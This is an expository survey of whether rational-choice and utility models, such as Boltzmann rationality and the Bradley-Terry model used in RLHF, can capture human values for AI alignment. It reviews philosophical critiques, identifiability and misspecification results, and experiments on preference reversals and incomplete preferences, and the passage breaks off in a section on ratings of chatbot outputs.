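# Can rational choice models represent human values for AI alignment?

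## The rational choice model and the 2024 critique of it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. This requires some account of what people value, which is hard to write by hand even for small tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. So researchers usually watch what people do, or ask them which of two results they like better, and infer a function that gives higher numbers to whatever people seem to prefer.

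Inferring people's preferences from their choices requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The usual one is the rational choice model from economics, in which a person chooses, exactly or approximately, whatever best satisfies their preferences.

### From a ranking to a number

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who likes Cardiff at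 least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

These numbers represent only the order of the traveller's preferences. To measure how much better one option is than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries in their 1944 theory. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability of Cardiff is varied until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok has a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

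The method works only if preferences over lotteries satisfy two further axioms. Continuity means that when one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is as good as the middle one. Independence means that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The preferences then determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

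People do break these axioms. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If both options lose a 66% chance of $2,400, many of the same people prefer the resulting 33% chance of $2,500 to the 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function over these prizes produces both preferences.

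Completeness causes the most trouble for alignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from indifference because an indifferent person will switch to whichever option comes with a small bonus, while a person who cannot compare the two may still be unable to choose. Some of these gaps close after a little thought or new information. Others could close in several ways, and some may never close because the person has no common basis for comparing the advantages of each option.

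An observer who sees only choices will miss all of this. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, an idea known as revealed preference. Under this definition, completeness holds automatically as long as the person has to pick something. Someone forced to choose between the pandas and the pyramids counts as preferring whichever they pick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that reading, a person can choose without having had a preference.

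### Adding noise

Nobody picks the best option every time, so the version of the model that AI researchers use is probabilistic. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics, and it makes the probability of a choice rise exponentially with its utility:

P(choice) = exp(β × utility of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose two options have utilities 2 and 1. At β = 0 the utilities have no effect, and the person picks the better option 50% of the time. At β = 1 the probability is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 7.39 ÷ 10.11, which is 73%. At β = 3 it is e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e³), about 95%. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference in utility, so options worth 12 and 11 would give the same three percentages.

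*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one derivation of the exponential, which assumes that people perceive each utility with a random error that follows a Gumbel distribution and then choose whatever looks best. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) start instead from a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β.

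A third derivation starts from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds between two options should not change when a third appears. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) adds that the odds should depend only on the difference in utility, and that better options should be more likely to be chosen. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, while the corresponding utility differences add. The odds are therefore an increasing function of the utility difference that turns sums into products, and such a function has to be exponential.

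Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose and does not claim that people obey them. The condition fails when options resemble each other. A commuter might take the train half the time and the bus half the time. If a second, identical bus is added, the formula predicts that the commuter will take each vehicle a third of the time, and so will take the train less often even though the second bus offers nothing new. With only two options, the condition excludes nothing, because any curve that rises with the utility difference satisfies it.

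### Where the formula enters AI training

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step or response, and a learning system tries to maximise the total. The method uses Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula to work back from choices to rewards. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that someone values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or the other way round, and then sees the person choose tea. With β = 1, the observer's confidence that the person prefers tea rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 3, the same choice raises it to 95%. How much the observer learns from a choice therefore depends on how rational they assume the person is.

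Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula can describe many kinds of human behaviour if the observer specifies what the person was choosing from. In their example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person who compares two routes that both reach the goal reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A person who demonstrates a route implicitly chooses it over all other possible routes, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot learns about the goal too. Even switching the robot off counts as a choice, because the person could have let it continue. The weakness of this approach is that the observer has to guess the set of options, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong reward.

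Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the formula to pairwise comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use the formula to fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The two-option form of the formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. It works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

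Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to deep learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The team trained one neural network to assign rewards whose totals for the two clips predicted the contractors' answers, and a second network to earn as much of that reward as possible. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

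Two details of that 2017 experiment are relevant to the later dispute. First, contractors could declare two clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The team recorded ties as an even split but left the other pairs out of the data, so the reward model learned nothing from clips that contractors couldn't compare. Second, the plain formula needed extra noise. The team assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even when the right answer is obvious.

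Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers still typically keep the noise uniform by holding β constant across annotators and questions.

### The three objections

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise a group of four ideas that they call preferentism. Only one of the four concerns how to model people: the idea that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. They raise three objections to it, and a reader can accept any one without the others.

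One criticism is that human errors are systematic. People respond to how a question is framed, anchor on the first number they hear, feel losses more than equal gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Many everyday decisions are also too complex for anyone to compute the best answer, so people fall back on rules of thumb. The Boltzmann formula, with any β above zero, assumes that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so mistakes average out as more answers are collected. Collecting more answers doesn't correct a bias that most people share. Horter and colleagues use an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Most people who read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. They must be wrong,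 because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model that fits their answers will score the wrong option higher. Changing β for all answers at once changes the size of this error but not its direction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if known biases were added to the model by hand, any bias missing from the list would still distort the result. They favour resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make good use of limited mental resources, so that many errors follow a predictable pattern. This would correct how the model relates preferences to choices but keep the utility function. They acknowledge that most work on resource rationality still represents what people want on a single scale.

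The next objection is that a utility function cannot record that a person is unable to compare two outcomes, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Even if the person has no settled ranking, a fitted utility function will assign one option a higher value or assign both the same value. A system that acts on this function may then consistently push people towards one side of a question they have not settled.

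Reward functions also have difficulty representing values that depend on the past. In the standard form, the value of a course of action is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Handing someone £20 on Friday therefore gets the same reward whether or not it keeps a promise made on Monday. The standard remedy is to include the promise in the state, which works if the designer knows in advance which parts of the past matter. A utility function over entire histories doesn't need this remedy, but it is so flexible that it can explain any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, or they may assign a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else.

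The complaint about promises seems weaker than the one about incomparable outcomes, at least for chatbots. RLHF scores a whole response, so the reward model can account for a commitment made earlier in the text. More context does not resolve the complaint about incomparable outcomes, because the reward model still outputs a single number.

The last objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people construct preferences from reasons, so preferences are not the source of values. These reasons draw on thick evaluative concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which describe a thing and evaluate it at once. "Preference" is a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. Two people may prefer the same answer from a chatbot, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind. If the next answer is honest but unkind, a model based only on their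 rankings cannot predict which of them would still like it.

An obvious reply is to make helpfulness, honesty and other values inputs to the utility function, each with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but think it falls short. It assumes that people can always trade one value off against another, which raises the problem of gaps again. It also treats helpfulness as a feature that one can read off an action, whereas judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. This second objection is weaker against a large neural network than against a hand-built list of features, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. They propose modelling evaluation, the weighing of values and the final decision as separate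 stages.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover a lot of ground and keep each argument brief, and they say they do not aim to make a decisive case for any single thesis. They call the rational choice assumption "wildly successful" in economics and accept that utility functions are useful in practice because they are compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation. They also think people are usually willing to trade off their values within a single task, so a local utility function can represent what they want there. They object to extending this from such tasks to a person's values in general.

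### How common the model is

The 2024 critique is aimed at a dominant practice, and Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked whether the practice is in fact dominant. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they read and annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. Utility maximisation was, explicitly or implicitly, part of the technical method in 87%.

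The way Smart and colleagues selected papers pushes these figures up. They started with the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues and three other well-known papers, which were about training language models as assistants or to follow instructions, largely with human feedback. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the four, ranked them by citations and kept 94 that dealt seriously with values. Papers that cite the founding work on RLHF will tend to use RLHF, which maximises a learned reward by construction, so Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising. The figure counts the techniques used, and a researcher can fit a Bradley-Terry model because it trains well and hold no view on whether people maximise anything.

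The annotators also disagreed more than the headline numbers suggest. They gave the same answer about 85% of the time on average, but when most papers fall into one category, two readers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.22 on whether a paper defines value, 0.37 on utility maximisation and 0.47 on preferences versus principles. Kappa can understate agreement when the categories are this unbalanced, and an alternative measure that adjusts for the imbalance gives 0.50, 0.69 and 0.71 for the same questions. The broad finding that preferences dominate this literature probably holds, but the 79% figure is less certain. The sample also stops in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the current field, in which, as Lambert writes, RLHF is one part of a larger training process that also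 rewards models for answers a program can check.

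## What mathematics shows about inferring values from choices

A person's behaviour alone does not reveal their reward function, even if the rational choice model is right that they have one and that their behaviour somehow comes from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for the easiest possible case, in which the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

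"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same behaviour.

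### One behaviour, several explanations

Someone who drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon could be described in three ways. Those choices may have a reward of 1 and the alternatives 0, with the person picking whatever scores highest. Those choices may instead have a reward of −1 and the alternatives 0, with the person picking whatever scores lowest. Or the person may care about nothing and follow a fixed habit. All three descriptions predict the same drinks every day, but an AI should bring morning tea to the first person and keep it away from the second, who reliably picks what they hate. Whether it brings tea makes no difference to the third.

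Watching the person in new situations may not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever they do there. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under at least one reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one above, and it counts against the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three above contain almost nothing else, since "give 1 to whatever the person does" adds only a line or two of code. The true explanation is longer because it must also record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, a full account of anchoring would have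 to specify why it seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Simplicity also can't separate the true reward from its exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the wrong explanations are close to the simplest, provided that the programming language used to measure simplicity isn't chosen to favor a particular explanation. They also argue that the true explanation is longer, but call this a conjecture.

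One reply is that people do not plan in arbitrary ways. They have limited time, memory and attention, and knowing those limits could rule out most of the alternatives. This is correct up to a point. Even the Boltzmann formula, with β above zero, excludes the two odd tea drinkers, because someone who hated tea would rarely choose it and someone who cared about nothing would choose at random.

But a theory of human limits has to include assumptions about what a person would have done without those limits, and so which of their actions count as mistakes. Behaviour alone doesn't supply these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They doubt that resource rationality can easily provide them, partly because it may treat biases as sensible adaptations to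 an ancestral environment, and human goals are not evolution's goals. They still hope that a small set of assumptions would be enough.

Anyone who infers values from behaviour needs some model of how people err, including the critics who want to replace the rational choice model. So the theorem doesn't count against that model in particular. The practical issue is how much damage a wrong model of how people err does.

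### How wrong the model can be

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited, using two criteria for success. The lenient one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, where a policy is a plan for what to do in every situation. The strict one requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

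The Boltzmann model meets the lenient standard of finding the best policies if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best action more often than any other. The probabilities don't have to follow an exponential curve. For example, the person could pick the best of four options 40% of the time and the others 35%, 15% and 10% of the time, even if the 35% option is the worst of the four. The Linda problem doesn't meet these conditions, because most people pick the wrong answer.

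Under the strict standard, the model is robust only to a wrong β. A wrong β multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Other errors can change the order of policies below the best one. This matters if training produces an AI that is good but not optimal at earning the reward, because the reward then has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

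Assuming perfect optimality is much more fragile. The learner takes the actions it sees in a situation to be exactly the best ones there, so it cannot classify any of them as a mistake. If a chess player blunders away a queen, the learner concludes that the player meant to lose it. Any departure from the assumed behaviour changes the inferred goal, and the model tolerates no error, even by the lenient standard.

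The Boltzmann model also assumes that the learner knows how actions change the world and knows the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. Suppose someone values healthy teeth but discounts the future steeply, and so skips the dentist. A learner that assumes a low discount rate will infer that they don't care much about their teeth. Skalse and Abate found that the usual models fail both standards if either assumption is wrong, and they note that researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

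Both standards demand an exact match, and a model that falls slightly short can produce a very wrong reward. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where exactly opposite rewards are at distance 1. Any error about how actions change the world, however small, can put the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated. Under the Boltzmann model, a tiny difference in behaviour can produce an error close to 1. For example, someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but the first prefers tea and the second prefers coffee.

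These worst cases do not show that typical errors are large. The proof about small differences in behaviour relies on people who barely care either way, and Skalse and Abate expect such people to be rare.

### Close calls and hidden differences

RLHF relies mostly on comparisons, where the person's attention is another unknown. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models it with the log-odds of a choice, which is the logarithm of the probability of choosing one option divided by the probability of choosing the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two scores. Xing instead uses:

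log-odds = default + attention × reward gap

The reward gap is the difference the person would see after careful thought. Attention works like β but varies from one pair of answers to the next. The default covers influences such as the order or format of the answers.

With no default, a reward gap of 0.2 at an attention of 1 and a gap of 2 at an attention of 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.2, so people choose the better answer 55% of the time in either case. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates a small difference for both, even though the larger gap might reflect a serious factual error that most readers miss in a fluent answer. Collecting more votes makes the 55% estimate more precise but doesn't show which gap produced it.

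If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the rewards and doesn't change their ranking. If it varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when most people choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Readers easily see that B is better than C but struggle with the other pairs. The table uses one of the strengths at which Xing reports the reversal.

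| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | How often people choose the better answer | What the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In a Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Here the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, which add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. The fitted choice probabilities are therefore off by about 13 percentage points for every pair. The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its advantage over C is so easy to see.

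Counting majorities would have ranked these answers correctly, so the votes do contain the right order. But this works only if there are no defaults. Xing proves that when defaults can take any value, every possible set of rewards fits the votes perfectly. A larger reward model doesn't fix this problem, which is much the same as the one Armstrong and Mindermann found with planners.

If the adding-up rule holds, the log-odds around a loop from A to B to C and back to A should sum to zero, apart from sampling noise. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Loops whose log-odds did not sum to zero accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (p = 0.008). Noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would exceed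 3.5% only one time in twenty.

So no single set of scores generated those votes, but the best set loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and Xing estimates that much of that loss is noise. The result weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and many prompts, so loops could appear even if each voter had consistent scores for each prompt. The Arena data are evidence against one score per chatbot for the whole crowd, but they provide little evidence about whether attention or anything else distorts an individual's choices.

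Response times might help separate close calls from hidden differences. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. The experimenters knew how much nearer one bar was than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. It is unclear whether the same pattern in response times holds for judging chatbot answers, since a reader who misses an error may also decide quickly.

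### Options that a person cannot compare

Attention is a measurement problem, because a true reward may still exist. Incomplete preferences are a deeper problem for the model. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. The student finds neither option better, and he is still torn after learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war effort than he had thought. If the options had been equally good, this would have made joining the better one.

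Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. Someone who prefers the improved option to the original, but still does not prefer it to the alternative, has preferences that no utility function can represent. Some philosophers reply that the student has a ranking but doesn't know it. Wang disagrees and describes this as a minority view.

The test is harder to apply to noisy choices, because a noisy chooser might also fail to react to a small improvement. Wang gives the example of choosing between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Suppose someone chooses between them at random, even after the price of Lisbon falls by €10. A low β would explain that. But the same person would surely choose the discounted Lisbon trip over the same trip at its original price, say 99% of the time, which requires a high β. Bradley-Terry scores can't fit all three comparisons,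 because the log-odds around the cycle would have to sum to zero, and they are 4.6, 0 and 0. Xing's model does fit, if the person pays little attention whenever the cities differ. Choices alone therefore can't establish whether someone is unable to compare two options or just hasn't looked closely, though extra time to think should help only in the second case.

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. Many combine their objectives into one weighted sum, which assumes that every pair of options can be ranked. Others first list the options that can't be improved on for one objective without doing worse on another. A choice between two options on that list may be hard, but it may also be a tie or easy. For example, preventing a genocide and eating a slice of cake could both be on the list, because eating the cake is better for the objective of enjoying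 food.

Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can also make them look less rational than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that someone in this position may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. A learner that assumes complete preferences will interpret the reversal as an error. In the kind of model they study, a robot either acts or lets the person decide. It has less reason to defer if it considers the person irrational and is also too sure of what they want.

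### Several priorities at once

Some choices are hard because people care about several things. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges a decision rule by several weighted priorities, such as saving the most people or protecting family. Each priority ranks whole rules, but the person is only asked about single cases.

Asking about one choice at a time can be enough to hide a priority. Suppose a rule must give each of two identical goods to Ann or Bob, and the person wants them to get one each. The person would then want the first good to go to whoever doesn't get the second. If the question doesn't specify who gets the second, equality favors neither Ann nor Bob, and any other priority decides the answer. Suppose that equal shares have 90% of the weight and helping family has 10%, and that Ann is family. The person will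 tend to answer "Ann" for each good, and a standard learner will conclude that Ann should get both. By the person's own priorities, that rule scores 0.10, while giving one good to each scores 0.95. Asking more questions of this kind would never reveal the weight on equality.

The exact cancellation depends on the person giving equal weight to everything the rule might do elsewhere, and real people may well assume something more specific. The questions are also flawed, because a utility function over whole rules represents this person's priorities. Asking about the two goods together would fix this flaw.

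Another difficulty is that a single score cannot distinguish indifference from conflict between priorities. Flanigan and Si instead total the evidence for each option separately. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are high and similar, the person is conflicted, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. A single score subtracts one total from the other, so it is roughly zero in both cases.

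Flanigan and Si then simulated people choosing among candidates with five features, using 40 random sets of true weights. When forced to answer while undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, went by their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In typical decisions, the learned rule lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake, but in the worst single decision it lost 17% to 39%.

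Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 for a standard learner whose simulated people always gave an answer, with exactly the noise the learner expected. It was 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers, as Christiano's team did in 2017 with clips that contractors couldn't compare. An undecided answer helps because it indicates that the priorities nearly balance, which narrows down the weights. Whether people said "conflicted", "indifferent" or just "undecided" made almost no difference.

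These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas real annotators might click "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The learner also chose its questions to be as informative as possible. At the most extreme level of indecision, the forced answers did better.

### A utility function that fits everything

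Defenders of utility functions can answer many of these problems by describing outcomes in more detail. If taking the Lisbon trip when the alternative was Barcelona counts as a different outcome from taking it when the alternative was a more expensive Lisbon trip, the choices no longer conflict. With enough detail, such a function fits any behaviour, as does a utility function over entire histories. Armstrong and Mindermann in effect construct one by assigning 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

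Adding one relevant detail, such as whether someone made a promise, can be worthwhile. Without any limit on the detail, the function is no longer informative about values, because it makes every action optimal. If someone keeps forgetting their medicine, the function rates forgetting as the best choice, and an AI that maximised it would let them forget. The behaviour is also no better evidence for this function than for the opposite function combined with a person who always picks the worst option. Choosing between the two again requires assumptions about what people can care about and how they make mistakes.

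In the Chatbot Arena data, a model with one score per chatbot has 31 adjustable numbers to explain the votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, so the votes can be inconsistent with it, and they were. If the model instead lets the value of a chatbot's answer depend on which chatbot it was up against, each pair gets its own number and the model fits any votes perfectly. But it can't predict votes for the other 422 pairs that the 32 chatbots can form.

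## What studies of people's choices and ratings show

If all of a person's choices follow from one ranking, they should reveal the same ranking however the question is asked. Psychologists tested this prediction long before chatbots were trained, and it often fails.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between pairs of bets and then, about an hour later, put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair usually won a modest amount. The other offered a bigger win at worse odds. A typical pair was:

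- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

For the pricing task, the students imagined that they owned a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one they would rather play. Across six pairs, the students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked more for the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time.

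Careless answers don't explain such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person had one true preference but sometimes reported the opposite, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No pair of error rates fitted the data. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, after answering three times with reminders of their earlier answers. They still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one.

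According to one interview transcript, a student had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. But his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. If he would also buy at those prices, an experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550, swap it for the first, and buy the first from him for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. The experimenters questioned 11 students about such reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how trades like these could lose them points, and two kept all their answers.

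Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Choosing has no such starting point. In another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, larger possible wins raised prices but had no effect on choices, while larger possible losses affected choices but not prices. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

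By 1995, Slovic was arguing from findings like these that people construct their preferences when asked and have no complete ranking to consult. On this view, they use whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference.

It's also possible that people have one ranking and that pricing distorts it. On average, the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their worth and the safer bets only 7 cents below, which looks like a bias in pricing. A learner could correct for that bias only if it had some reason to trust the choices over the prices, and behaviour doesn't provide one.

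### Whether people stand by their inconsistencies

One way to get such a reason is to show people their inconsistencies and see what they do. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules, including transitivity and independence, that could choose lotteries for them. On average, 85% of people accepted a rule. Only about 10% accepted the reversed versions that served as controls, such as picking C over A after preferring A to B and B to C.

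Everyone then made 33 lottery choices of a kind known to lead people to break the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave things as they were. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

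These corrections partly support the rational choice model as an account of what people would want on reflection, since someone who corrects an intransitive choice on seeing it probably made a mistake. They give less support to the model as a description of behaviour, because a learning system is usually given only the first answers. People also corrected 66% of their violations of transitivity but only 34% of their violations of independence, the axiom that the usual answers to Allais's problem break. In an online version with 500 people, those who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts. People who had accepted the reverse of independence changed their choices to fit that rule equally often, so some people may have followed whatever rule was on the screen.

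Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly control rules had made the other rules look good, so they left the control rules out. They had 237 students revisit all their choices, whether or not these broke a rule, and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won by choosing differently. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were deliberate, meaning that the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it. That share probably doesn't apply to choices in general, because the researchers picked lotteries where fear of regret gives people a reason to break the rules.

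In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the 2022 data and repeated one part with 451 people. They found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity and the irrelevance of extra options. Herweg and colleagues found instead that most of the clear transitivity violations in their data were deliberate. They didn't test the other rule.

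None of these experiments tested completeness, since people always had to pick a lottery. It is hard to test whether people can compare two options, because their answer has to affect what they are paid. If the experimenter flips a coin whenever someone says they can't decide, people who enjoy leaving things to chance will also say they can't decide. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) avoided this problem by estimating people's preferences from their answers about some lotteries and paying them according to the estimate. About 40% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two lotteries, though they rarely said so. When they had to choose anyway, their answers became less consistent.

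So incomplete preferences show up even for small sums of money, which have an obvious common scale. This is some reason to expect more of them for outcomes like political freedom and material security, but these studies didn't measure that. Gaps in a ranking don't make the rest of it unstable. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), an experiment on choices without risk, found that models with stable preferences that allowed for ties or gaps explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well.

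Moral judgements are somewhat unstable too. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answer about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Boltzmann rationality predicts a similar pattern, since it treats choices as least consistent when the options are close in value.

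### Ratings of AI outputs

Most people can see the point of asking who should get a kidney, but people who rate chatbots also have to score greetings and small talk. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these scores don't express a preference. They call them non-attitudes, a term from opinion research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway.

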